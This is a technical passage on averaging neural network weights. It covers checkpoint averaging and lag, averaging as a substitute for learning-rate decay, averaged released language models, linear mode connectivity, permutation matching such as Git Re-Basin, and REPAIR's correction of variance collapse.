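So far the minimum has stayed in one place and the weights have jittered around it. Suppose instead that a weight grows steadily by c per step, so that wₜ = ct. An exponential average mixes values from k steps ago in proportion to βᵏ, and the mean of k under these proportions is β/(1 − β). Once it has been running for long enough,

mₜ = c(t − β/(1 − β))

With β = 0.999, the average is 999 steps behind. A uniform average of the last T steps is (T − 1)/2 steps behind.

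If all the weights move along a straight line at constant speed, their average is an earlier network with the jitter removed. The average of a curved path lies inside the curve, at weights the run never visited.

The best window length, T, balances noise against lag. In the simplest case, noise adds C/T to the loss and lag adds DT, where C and D depend on the network and the stage of training. Their sum is smallest at T = √(C/D). Ajroldi and colleagues found this trade-off on AlgoPerf, a benchmark suite for training methods, using seven tasks that included translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Efficiency fell when the window was too short or too long, and a window of about 1% of the training budget worked well across the tasks. With averaging, networks reached their target scores in 78% of the steps the baseline needed.

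Averaging checkpoints over too long a window can make a language model perform worse. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a model that uses 1.3 billion of its 13 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). After 204 billion training tokens, a uniform average of ten checkpoints, spaced 16 billion tokens apart, performed worse than the latest checkpoint alone. The oldest checkpoint had seen only 60 billion tokens. At that stage, giving more weight to recent checkpoints worked best, but later in training the difference between the weighting schemes almost disappeared.

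Abrupt learning causes a larger distortion. The same network, f(x) = abx, can be trained to output 4x, with half the squared error as the loss, inputs with a mean square of 1, both weights starting at 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. Its output stays below 5% of its final size for about 150 steps, then climbs from 5% to 95% in about 75 more, and the weights end at (2, 2). An average drawn half from before the climb and half from after it has weights of about (1, 1), so it computes about x. The network's output was close to 0 before the climb and 4x after it, so the averaged weights match neither stage, nor the mean of the two outputs, which is about 2x.

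An exponential average with β = 0.999 also changes the apparent timing, because its output would take about 3,400 steps to rise from 5% to 95%. An analyst with only the averaged checkpoints might conclude that the network learned gradually, when it learned almost all at once. Any study of when a mechanism appears in training should therefore use the raw checkpoints, or at least an averaging window much shorter than the change it is looking for.

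### Valleys and rivers

During training, a language model's weights often seem to both jitter and drift. Researchers picture the loss as a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. The weights bounce between the walls while slowly moving downstream. *Through the River* (2025) uses this picture to explain averaging, which cancels the bouncing and leaves the weights closer to the river. The practical drawback it gives is the memory needed for an extra copy of the weights.

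Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in small GPT-2-style language models. The loss was lower halfway between two consecutive checkpoints than at either of them, as expected if the checkpoints were on opposite walls. Along the line from one average of eight checkpoints to the next, the loss fell steadily.

They also report that a single line accounts for more than 94% of the variance among five consecutive averages, and take this as evidence of steady movement downstream. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each average shares seven of its eight checkpoints with the next. If the checkpoints took independent random steps in a very high-dimensional space, with no overall direction, the overlap alone would put about 96% of the variance on one line. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing a random walk would not have this effect, but by this calculation it would when the averaging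 windows overlap.

Their method, Extra-Merge, provides more convincing evidence because it tests the direction itself. It moves the latest average further along the line until the loss stops falling. This lowered the loss in models of up to 2 billion weights, which suggests that the averages had indeed been lagging behind along a path of decreasing loss. On four reasoning benchmarks, Pythia-12B, a public language model, averaged 56.88% at its latest checkpoint, 57.07% with a uniform average and 57.47% with Extra-Merge. However, the step length was chosen using the same average score, so part of that small gain may come from the selection.

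### Averaging in place of learning-rate decay

Training usually ends with a period in which the learning rate falls towards zero. Since V is roughly proportional to the learning rate, this also removes jitter. Averaging has a precise connection with it, which *WSM* (2025) uses to turn decay schedules into averaging weights. (The initials stand for Warmup-Stable and Merge, and "merging" is the usual word for averaging checkpoints in this literature.) For three checkpoints,

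(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂)/3 = θ₀ + ⅔(θ₁ − θ₀) + ⅓(θ₂ − θ₁)

A uniform average of checkpoints applies the recorded updates with linearly decreasing strength, as if the learning rate had decayed during training. But a run with real decay would have reached different weights after its first reduced step, so its later gradients would have differed too.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *QAM*, assuming that the loss is quadratic. They multiply together one factor for each update, which gives (⅓ + ⅔t)(⅔ + ⅓t) in the case above. The coefficients of 1, t and t² are the averaging weights, here 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9 instead of three equal thirds. For plain gradient descent without noise on any quadratic loss, this average is exactly where the run with reduced steps would have ended.

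For other losses, the saved checkpoints do not determine where training would end if the step size were decayed. Wang and colleagues construct two smooth, bowl-shaped losses that produce identical checkpoints, with the same gradient and loss value at each, but lead to different endpoints when the step size is reduced. Except in special cases, no reconstruction from such a record can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times the cube of the step size. An average of checkpoints may resemble the network that decay would have produced, but it is a different network, so an interpretation of one needs checking on the other.

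Researchers disagree about whether averaging can replace learning-rate decay in practice. Li and colleagues split a training run after 1.4 trillion tokens and continued both branches for another 250 billion, one with a constant learning rate and one with decay. Averaged weights from the constant-rate branch performed better than the decayed model at first and about equally well later. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that, for language models with 150 and 300 million weights, averaging with a constant or slowly falling learning rate reached about the same final loss as a carefully tuned decay schedule.

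Ajroldi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Replacing learning-rate decay with averaging gave worse results on all their tasks except medical imaging, where results varied a lot between runs. Their tasks are more diverse, so averaging looks like a reasonable substitute for decay in language-model pretraining at the scales tested so far, but not in general. They also found that averaging adds little once the learning rate has decayed to zero, as we would expect from the formula for V.

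### When averaging helps language models

Averaging can produce large gains while the learning rate is still high. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it raised the score of Li and colleagues' 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6. A model with 100 billion weights went from 54.3 to 61.6.

Li and colleagues attribute such gains to complementary errors among the checkpoints, and they give a condition under which the averaged weights have a lower loss than the mean loss of the checkpoints. In a bowl-shaped region, this condition always holds unless the checkpoints are identical. The mean loss exceeds the loss of the mean weights by ½ tr(HΣ), where H now holds the second derivatives of the loss, and in a bowl this cannot be negative. Complementary errors determine how large the gain is. The argument does not guarantee that the average beats the latest checkpoint or the best one,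 which is what a developer would want to know.

The experiments in *QAM* show how much the comparison matters. Wang and colleagues averaged 5 to 40 checkpoints from two public language models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenEuroLLM-Prelude-9B, and tested the averaged models on 15 tasks. All the checkpoints came from training at a constant learning rate.

| QAM average compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
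| Mean score of the checkpoints in the window | 105 of 108 groups of tasks |
| Latest checkpoint | 219 of 270 |
| Best checkpoint for each task | 147 of 270 |

The comparisons share training runs and test questions, so they amount to far fewer than 270 independent trials. The best checkpoint for each task is also a harsh standard, since nobody would know in advance which one to pick.

Even within one run, a sensible-looking average over a long window could still be a defective network. For the 9-billion-weight model, the QAM average of 40 checkpoints scored more than 32 points higher in mathematics than the WSM average of the same checkpoints, although the two differed only in how much weight each checkpoint received. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the WSM average failing to generate text properly.

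### Released models that are averages

Some published language models are already averages. For example, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the base model of A.X K2 is an average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, with more weight on the recent ones. The checkpoints were 25 steps apart, so the window covers only 125 steps, or about 8 billion tokens. In directions with a relaxation time of thousands of steps, the released weights should hardly differ from the last checkpoint. According to the report, the average was consistently better than any single checkpoint in the window.

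Reconstructing such an average requires the weight given to each checkpoint, because the name of a scheme can be ambiguous. In *QAM*, a "1−√" decay gives the oldest of six checkpoints the largest weight, 0.41, and the newest the smallest, 0.09. The A.X K2 report uses the same name but describes the reverse order.

Other developers have tested averaging and decided against relying on it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that uniform and exponential averages of the model's final checkpoints brought small gains in German, but with a trade-off. The developers did not treat averaging as a decisive source of capability. They used a single checkpoint for their main evaluation of the base model and as the starting point for training on longer texts.

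The evidence on two better-known models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, is less direct. Li and colleagues note that both models' technical reports mention merging during pretraining without disclosing the details. Ajroldi and colleagues say that the DeepSeek developers kept an exponential average alongside ordinary learning-rate decay. Neither account settles whether the published DeepSeek weights are an average, since the developers could have kept one during training without releasing it.

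In *Training for the Model You Return*, Au and Block (2026) write that many language-model pipelines return an average of the weights rather than the final weights, and they propose adapting training to this. Their method, PACE, pulls the current weights towards their exponential average at each step. Because the average then influences the run, the formulas for ordinary Polyak–Ruppert averaging no longer apply directly to the checkpoints.

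Averaging raises no special difficulty for someone auditing a released average, because the average is the network people use. A researcher studying how a model developed has to be more careful, because if the public checkpoints are raw but the final model is an average, the last change in the series is partly due to averaging. Li and colleagues' 100-billion-weight model gained 7.3 points on HumanEval from averaging, with no further training.

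## Averaging separate runs without matching neurons

Averaging the weights of two training runs often works if the runs share their first few thousand steps, but usually fails if they share only an architecture, a dataset and a list of settings. It can fail because the runs learned different solutions, or because they learned the same solution with their hidden neurons in a different order. The average's poor performance is not enough to tell which of these happened.

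### Runs that share a beginning

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a test of how much training two runs have to share. They train a network for k steps, make two copies, and train each copy to the end with its own batch order and its own random alterations of the training images. They then measure the error (the share of images the network gets wrong) at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final networks. The highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends is a barrier like the loss barrier, but based on error instead of loss. If it is below 2 percentage points, they call the network stable from step k. Each of their results is a mean over nine comparisons.

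With k = 0, the copies have the same starting weights and differ only in the randomness of training. In four of the study's five standard networks, the error still rose to the level of random guessing somewhere on the line between the copies. These networks needed some shared training before averaging worked. In the fifth, LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the error rose by less than a percentage point.

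| Network | Images | Shared training needed for stability |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% (1,000 steps) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% (2,000 steps) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% (28 passes through the data) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% (18 passes through the data) |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed more shared training before the runs split, and Inception-v3 was still unstable at the latest split the study tested.

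A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which might explain the falling barriers by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at the split and gave the copies a full-length training run from there, whatever the value of k. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The barriers therefore depend on the state of the network at the split, not on how long the copies train afterwards. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the finding that standard vision models settle into one linearly connected region early in training, after which randomness only affects where in that region they end up.

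In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured the accuracy of the averages themselves. Averages of two or five networks were as accurate as an ordinary run when the networks shared a very short start, and more accurate when they shared a moderately long one.

They also mixed the runs in random proportions instead of taking the midpoint, drawing one proportion for the whole network, one for each layer or one for each weight. If the runs had shared at least half of their training, even the per-weight mixtures matched the accuracy of an ordinary run.

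The per-weight test is much stricter than testing the plain average. In the network f(x) = abx, the weights (2, 2) and (1.6, 2.5) both give 4x, and their average gives 4.05x. But a per-weight mixture can take a from one network and b from the other, which gives 3.2x or 5x. So the average can work even though the two weights still depend on each other. An analyst who wants to interpret the mean of a single weight needs something closer to the per-weight condition. In this experiment, meeting that condition took half of training rather than a few percent of it.

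In the MIT thesis *How early can we average Neural Networks?*, Nasimov (2023) calls the shared network the parent and the branches its children. Averaging the children helped even when the parent had trained very little and the children had trained for a long time. The average of several children often outperformed every one of them, which the absence of a barrier alone would not guarantee. Nasimov attributes this to the loss becoming sufficiently convex, or bowl-shaped, early in training. Averaging the parent with a single child also lowered training and test loss. This is ordinary checkpoint averaging, because a parent and its child lie on the same training trajectory.

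Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick (2024), in *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains*, trained copies of a network with different batch randomness and found points between the copies' weights that performed significantly better than the copies. Further training from such a point either failed to improve performance or made it worse, which effectively cancelled the gain. Almost all of the improvement and later decline was on the harder training examples.

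Iyer and colleagues describe the interpolated networks as lying in unfavourable regions of the loss landscape. The noisy quadratic model of late training suggests that the gain from averaging can disappear when training resumes, even if the loss is a perfect bowl. In the model's steep direction, a single network had a variance of 0.053 around the minimum, and the mean of two independent networks has half that. If training resumes from the mean at the same learning rate, the variance returns to 0.049 after ten steps. The average is closer to the minimum than training at that learning rate can stay, so an interpretation of it describes a network that training would quickly move away from.

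### One changed weight

In the branching experiments, the two copies train on different random batches until the end. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, made a single change to one copy, and then trained both on the same batches with the same image augmentations. The training was deterministic, so any difference between the final networks must have come from that change.

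The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Changing the starting weights by only 0.01% of their usual scale led to a large loss barrier at the end of training, as did changing a single weight.

This sensitivity fades quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier. This fits the earlier branching experiments, in which ResNet-20 became stable to different batches only after 3% of training. Random batches disturb a run repeatedly, whereas these changes disturbed it only once.

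At the start of training, the direction of a change to the weights matters less than its timing. Kwok and colleagues tried changes along the gradient of a random batch, which resemble an extra training step, and changes in random directions. Training was less sensitive to the random directions, but both kinds of change led to high barriers when applied to the starting weights. Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) each made training more stable. Combining the wide network with a warm-up ten times as long helped further, but changes at the very start still produced barriers.

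A random seed may not fully determine the outcome of a run. Kwok and colleagues count hardware among the sources of training noise, because some processors do not always give the same result for the same calculation. If this happens in the first few steps, two runs with the same seed may become too far apart to average.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two copies had simply swapped some of their neurons. They used a matching algorithm to reorder one copy's neurons so that its weights were as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not fall. Because matching does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different starting weights, they conclude that their copies had probably learned different functions. The copies' representations also differed more after earlier and larger changes. They acknowledge that a better algorithm might still find a reordering that this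 one missed, but the simplest reading is that networks with the same starting weights can reach different solutions.

Networks that start from a pretrained model are far more stable, often by orders of magnitude. But more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, was also less stable after longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

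The distance between two networks' weights is also an unreliable guide to whether their average will work. Larger distances went with larger barriers for ResNet-20, but there was little or no such relation for the fine-tuned language models, so the only safe check is to test the averaged network.

### Neurons in a different order

Runs with different starting weights have an additional problem, which a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show. The neurons use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the network computes

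ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Another run might end with input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights. That network also computes |x|, but with the neurons' roles swapped. Averaging the two runs gives input weights of (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

This is an example of permutation symmetry. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. In the example, the network at position α on the line between the two runs computes |2α − 1| · |x|. If the correct answer is |x| and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the squared-error loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Swapping the two neurons in one of the networks before averaging removes this barrier, and matching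 algorithms search for such reorderings in larger networks.

In the same example, an unmatched average tends to shrink towards zero as runs are added. If each run is equally likely to end in either order, the average of k runs has input weights (m, −m), where m is the mean of k random signs, and the averaged network computes |m| · |x|. The typical size of m is 1/√k, which is about 0.32 for ten runs and 0.1 for a hundred.

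The neurons in a layer of size n can be ordered in n! ways, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for n = 100. Suppose two runs learn the same 100 roles and assign them to positions at random. On average, only one position will have the same role in both runs, and this is true for a layer of any size. Almost every entry of the average therefore combines weights with unrelated roles.

Runs that share their starting weights largely avoid this problem, because those weights already favour one assignment of roles to neurons. In the |x| network, a neuron that starts with a positive input weight responds only to positive inputs, so it normally keeps that role. Such runs may still learn different solutions, as the experiments with single changed weights show, but reordering is less likely to be the reason.

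NeuroData's *Trying to learn distributions on NNs trained on the same task*, a public notebook of code and results, gives an example with real data. Eight networks, each with one hidden layer of 15 neurons, learned to recognise digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels. They started from different random weights and trained on different random selections of 70% of the images. Their accuracies on the remaining images ranged from 93.5% to 96.9%, but the network with their mean weights had an accuracy of only 27.1%.

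Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the averaged network kept a little of what the eight networks had learned. This may be because the pixels and the ten labels have fixed positions in every network, and only the order of the hidden neurons can differ. If anything, the test overstated the averaged network's accuracy, because it used a new random selection of 70% of the images, and each of the eight networks had already trained on most of them.

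After NeuroData matched the hidden neurons of each network to those of the most accurate one, the average reached 70.9%. Neuron order therefore accounted for a large part of the failure in this case, but the matched average was still more than 20 points below the worst of the eight networks. NeuroData suspects that a plain mean also fails because it ignores how the weights depend on one another. The network f(x) = abx has this problem even though its single hidden neuron cannot be out of order. The weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) both compute 4x, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), computes 6.25x.

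### Ten physics-informed networks per equation

Some physicists have used unmatched averages to look for physical laws in trained weights. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi, 2026) studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and estimates a physical quantity u at that point. Its loss measures how badly the estimate violates the equation and its initial and boundary conditions, so the network can learn without examples of the correct solution.

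Their main example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

The second term makes waves steepen, and the viscosity ν smooths them out. In the viscous version, ν is 0.01/π and u starts as a sine wave. In the inviscid version, ν is zero and u starts as a sudden step from 1 to 0. The correct solution is simple, because the step keeps its shape and moves right at a speed of ½. But a step has no ordinary derivative at the jump, and standard physics-informed networks are known to handle such shocks poorly.

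For both versions, Ganguly and colleagues used a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons and tanh as the nonlinear function. They also tested the Eikonal equation, which describes travel times, on a smaller network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each problem, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Every training step used all the data, so batch order had no effect.

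They compared the networks with reference solutions at 100 positions at time 0.3.

| Problem | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Viscous Burgers, all ten runs | 0.0019 | 0.026 to 0.043 |
| Inviscid Burgers, all ten runs | 0.135 to 0.142 | 0.51 to 0.63 |
| Eikonal, nine runs | 0.00002 to 0.00027 | 0.00007 to 0.0048 |
| Eikonal, the remaining run | 0.275 | 0.48 |

All ten viscous runs converged to essentially the same, correct solution. The ten inviscid runs also agreed closely with each other, but on a wrong solution. Each was off by more than 0.5 somewhere on a quantity that should be either 0 or 1. Averaging over seeds would not remove this shared error, just as it would not remove P-NET's wiring bias.

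The Eikonal runs have the opposite problem, a single outlier. Based on the published errors, the mean of the ten outputs would have an error of about 0.027, a hundred times that of the worst successful run. Anyone averaging these networks should first remove the failed run, which is easy to recognise here because it never reached a satisfactory loss.

### Mean weights against a baseline of chance

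For Burgers' equation, Ganguly and colleagues compared the weights of different runs position by position. One measure was the cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices, which is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular as lists of numbers:

cos(W, W′) = Σ WᵢⱼW′ᵢⱼ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a representative pair of runs, the similarities of the weights connecting consecutive hidden layers lay between −0.011 and 0.015 in the viscous case, and between −0.024 and 0.023 in the inviscid case. Other pairs gave similar results.

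The cosine similarity between two unrelated random matrices with 10,000 entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, so these values are roughly what chance would produce. The final layer had higher similarities, 0.15 and 0.18, but it has only 100 weights, and chance alone gives values of around 0.1 for that many. A single pair of runs is not enough to show that the output weights have anything in common.

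Ganguly and colleagues also computed the mean and standard deviation of every weight over the ten runs. They show the results for the first, fourth and seventh matrices between hidden layers. The mean matrices were dense and, like the matrices of individual runs, had no visible pattern.

Interpreting a mean matrix requires a baseline, because averaging random numbers does not give exactly zero. If the entries of ten matrices are independent with mean zero, the entries of their average are typically 1/√10, or about 0.32, times as large as those of one matrix. Even though the matrices share no structure, a plot of their average still shows positive and negative patches.

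If the corresponding entries of any two runs have a correlation of ρ instead, the relative size of the average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10)

The ratio is 0.33 for ρ = 0.01, 0.44 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.74 for ρ = 0.5. With 10,000 entries per matrix, chance moves the ratio by only about 0.002, so the test would detect even a very weak shared pattern. Ganguly and colleagues show the mean matrices as images and don't report the ratio, but it should be close to 0.32 because they found almost no correlation between runs.

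A network built from these mean matrices would almost certainly not solve the equation. If each original layer roughly preserves a signal's strength, seven matrices with 0.32 times the usual weights would reduce the signal to about 0.0003 of its strength before it reached the output layer. The averaged network's output would be nearly constant and would depend mainly on the averaged biases (the constants each neuron adds to its input).

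Comparing the runs with the 0.32 baseline can only detect what they share at the same positions, because Ganguly and colleagues did not match the neurons first. Runs that fail to beat the baseline may still have something in common. Networks with tanh neurons have a second symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten exact copies of one solved network, each given a random order of neurons and random signs, would also have near-zero cosine similarities and mean matrices without structure.

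The same caution applies to their comparison of individual neurons. In the Eikonal networks, a few neurons were especially active, but they were different ones in each run. Ganguly and colleagues infer that no neuron has an intrinsic role tied to the problem. Their result shows that no role is tied to a fixed position, but each run might still contain similar roles at different positions. Only a comparison of matched neurons could rule that out.

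### Weights as a physical kernel

Behind this search for structure is an idea from Succi (2025), in *A note on the physical interpretation of neural PDE's*. He treats the neurons of a layer as points in space, and the passage from layer to layer as the passage of time. A weight W(q, q′) is then a physical kernel: it gives the influence of the signal at position q′ on the next value at position q. He summarises the kernel by its moments,

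Wₖ(q) = ∫ rᵏ W(q, q + r) dr

where r is the distance between the two positions. W₀ rescales the signal, W₁ corresponds to the speed at which it travels, and W₂ to how fast it spreads out. This would give whole weight matrices a physical meaning, even though no single weight has one.

For example, suppose a signal travels to the right at speed U and spreads with diffusion coefficient D. A standard numerical method can update its value at each point from that point and its two neighbours. The corresponding weight matrix has only three non-zero entries in each row:

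- D + U/2 for the left neighbour
- 1 − 2D for the point itself
- D − U/2 for the right neighbour

The left neighbour is at distance −1 and the right neighbour at distance 1, so the moments are W₀ = 1, W₁ = −U and W₂ = 2D. An analyst could therefore recover both physical constants from the matrix alone.

However, this works only if the distance between two neurons is meaningful. Suppose U = 0 and D = ¼, so that the entries are ¼, ½ and ¼ and the second moment is ½. Suppose we then shuffle the neurons in the same way in every layer, so that one point's two neighbours end up 40 positions to its right and 17 positions to its left. The network still computes the same function, provided its inputs and outputs are reconnected to match. But at that point the second moment rises from ½ to about 472, and the first moment rises from 0 to 5.75. The signal therefore appears to travel, and to spread almost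 a thousand times faster, although its actual behaviour has not changed.

The order of the hidden neurons in an ordinary fully connected network is arbitrary, so these moments have no fixed meaning for one run, let alone an average of ten. They could be meaningful in a network whose architecture fixes the positions of its neurons, for instance by connecting only neighbours. Succi suggests that networks could use a restricted class of weight matrices with a physical interpretation.

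Ganguly and colleagues had good reason to look for such matrices, since numerical methods for Burgers' equation use them. They conclude that the trained networks do not reproduce them. The individual weight matrices support this conclusion much better than the mean matrices do. Reordering rows and columns moves a matrix's entries but does not change how many are zero, so a dense matrix cannot be a three-entry matrix with its neurons out of order. The mean matrices would have looked patternless even if the networks had learned three-entry matrices, because averaging ten shuffled copies scatters the entries and destroys the band.

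### Similar singular values

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Reordering neurons or flipping their signs does not change these values, so the study could compare them across runs without matching neurons. Ganguly and colleagues found that the singular values of corresponding matrices varied little across the ten runs, even though the matrices themselves were uncorrelated.

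The agreement was not exact. The paper also gives the relative distances between the matrices of two runs, which, together with the cosine similarities, determine the matrices' relative sizes. In the viscous pair, the weights between hidden layers were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as large in one run as in the other, and the weights from the input were nearly seven times as large. Singular values grow in proportion to the weights, so they must have differed too. In the inviscid pair, the sizes were much closer. This fits the paper's observation that the singular values were more alike across runs in the inviscid case, where every run had failed.

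Similar singular values may also be weak evidence of what the networks learned. *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)* (Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compared trained weights for the two Burgers problems with random matrices. Most of the singular values followed the pattern of a matrix with independent random entries. Any two large random matrices of the same shape and scale have nearly the same singular values, so most of the agreement between runs can be explained without assuming that the networks learned the same physics.

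Tucny and colleagues found a few singular values larger than a purely random matrix would have, and they suggest that learning may have produced them. But the departures from randomness were greater for the inviscid equation, which the network had failed to solve, so an unusual singular value need not be a sign of a correct solution. Comparing each network's singular values before and after training would at least separate what training changed from what was already in the random starting weights.

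## Matching neurons before averaging

Reordering one network's neurons before averaging does not change its accuracy, but the right order is hard to find. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

### An assignment problem

Let W_A and W_B hold the incoming weights of the same hidden layer in two networks, with one row per neuron. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so PW_B contains the rows of W_B in a new order. Matching looks for the P that maximises the inner product

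⟨W_A, PW_B⟩ = Σ (W_A)ᵢⱼ (PW_B)ᵢⱼ

Reordering rows does not change the sum of their squares. Since

‖W_A − PW_B‖² = ‖W_A‖² + ‖W_B‖² − 2⟨W_A, PW_B⟩

the permutation with the largest inner product also brings the two sets of weights as close together as possible.

Matching the neurons in a single layer is a linear assignment problem. The analyst fills a table with the similarity of every neuron in A to every neuron in B, then picks one entry from each row and column to make the total as large as possible. Taking the most similar pair first can give a lower total. Suppose the first neuron in A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two neurons in B, and the second has 0.8 and 0.1. Choosing the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other assignment gives 1.6. Standard algorithms find the best assignment quickly, without trying every ordering.

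In a deeper network, reordering a layer also rearranges the weights that leave it, so the layers depend on each other. Write Aₗ and Bₗ for the weights into layer l and Pₗ for that layer's permutation. With the neighbouring permutations held fixed, the similarity table for layer l is

Aₗ Pₗ₋₁ Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Bₗ₊₁

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that choosing all the permutations together is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known fast method always finds the best answer. Their algorithm visits the layers in random order, solves each layer's assignment problem with the others fixed, and repeats until no permutation changes. It always stops, but the solution it reaches may be only locally optimal.

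### Weights or activations

This procedure, called weight matching, needs no data. Activation matching instead runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond alike. The similarity table for a layer is Z_A Z_Bᵀ, where each row of Z lists one neuron's activations over all the inputs. The table does not depend on how the neighbouring layers are ordered, so each layer becomes a separate assignment problem. Some versions use correlations, which ignore differences in scale, and Ainsworth and colleagues found these worked equally well.

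A third method learns a permutation by directly reducing the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers but needed far more computation. Weight matching and activation matching performed about equally well, but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster and usually finished within minutes. All three methods clearly improved on plain averaging for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After matching, two wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights had no barrier between them, but a barrier remained on ImageNet.

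Ainsworth and colleagues argue from such results that the loss landscape often has nearly a single basin once permutations are accounted for. They also construct solutions that fit the data but that no permutation connects. The claim is therefore about the solutions that stochastic gradient descent tends to find, not about the architecture.

### More than two networks

Averaging over random seeds usually involves many runs. NeuroData matched each of its digit networks to the most accurate one, which is simple but gives that network a special role. The MergeMany procedure in *Git Re-Basin* has no fixed reference. It matches each network in turn to the mean of the others.

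*Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the matching algorithm assumes its inputs lie in a region of low loss, but the mean of unmatched networks is usually not a working network. The paper reports that this weakness also appears in experiments. Its alternative merges networks in pairs, so that eight become four, then two, then one.

This objection has less force for weight matching, because the inner product of a network with the mean of the others equals the mean of its inner products with each of them. Matching to the mean therefore maximises total similarity to the other networks, even if the mean network performs poorly. A more likely problem is that the other networks' neurons all start in different orders, so no reordering of one network can match many of them at once, and early choices may lock in a poor result.

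### Why averaged neurons go quiet

Good matching is not enough to make a deep averaged network work. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced much of the remaining failure to what they call variance collapse. Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs to the nonlinear function of two matched neurons, with equal variance over the data and a correlation of ρ. In the first hidden layer, the averaged neuron receives exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2, and

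variance of the average = (1 + ρ)/2 × variance of either neuron

If the neurons matched perfectly, ρ would be 1 and averaging would lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that ρ was typically only about 0.4, so the average keeps about 70% of the variance.

Deeper layers receive weakened signals and weaken them further. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, only 3% would be left after ten layers. This calculation is not exact beyond the first layer, but measurements also show the variance falling with depth. In a fully connected network with 35 layers, it fell almost to zero by the last layer, so the neurons there gave nearly the same output for every input. In VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance fell more than tenfold.

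Averaging more networks makes this worse. The average of ten networks whose matched neurons all correlate at 0.4 keeps only 46% of the variance.

REPAIR corrects the problem by rescaling and shifting each neuron in the averaged network. For a network at position α on the line between the two originals, it imposes two conditions:

- mean(X) = (1 − α) mean(X₁) + α mean(X₂)
- std(X) = (1 − α) std(X₁) + α std(X₂)

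Here std is the standard deviation over the training data. At the midpoint, a first-layer neuron with ρ = 0.4 must be multiplied by about 1.2. For matched ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the correction reduced the error barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it removed 90% of the barrier, leaving 1.5 percentage points. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) extends the same conditions from two networks to many.

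Jordan and colleagues point out that the barrier-free ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalisation instead of the more usual batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations separately for each input, so it probably makes part of the correction that REPAIR makes.

A repaired network is no longer the plain weight average, and rescaling restores only the strength of its signals. If two first-layer neurons have correlation ρ, their average correlates with each of them at √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.84 for ρ = 0.4, and multiplying the average by a constant does not change that. Even when the two neurons are uncorrelated, their average correlates with each at 0.71. An averaged neuron's similarity to both originals is therefore poor evidence that the originals are similar to each other.

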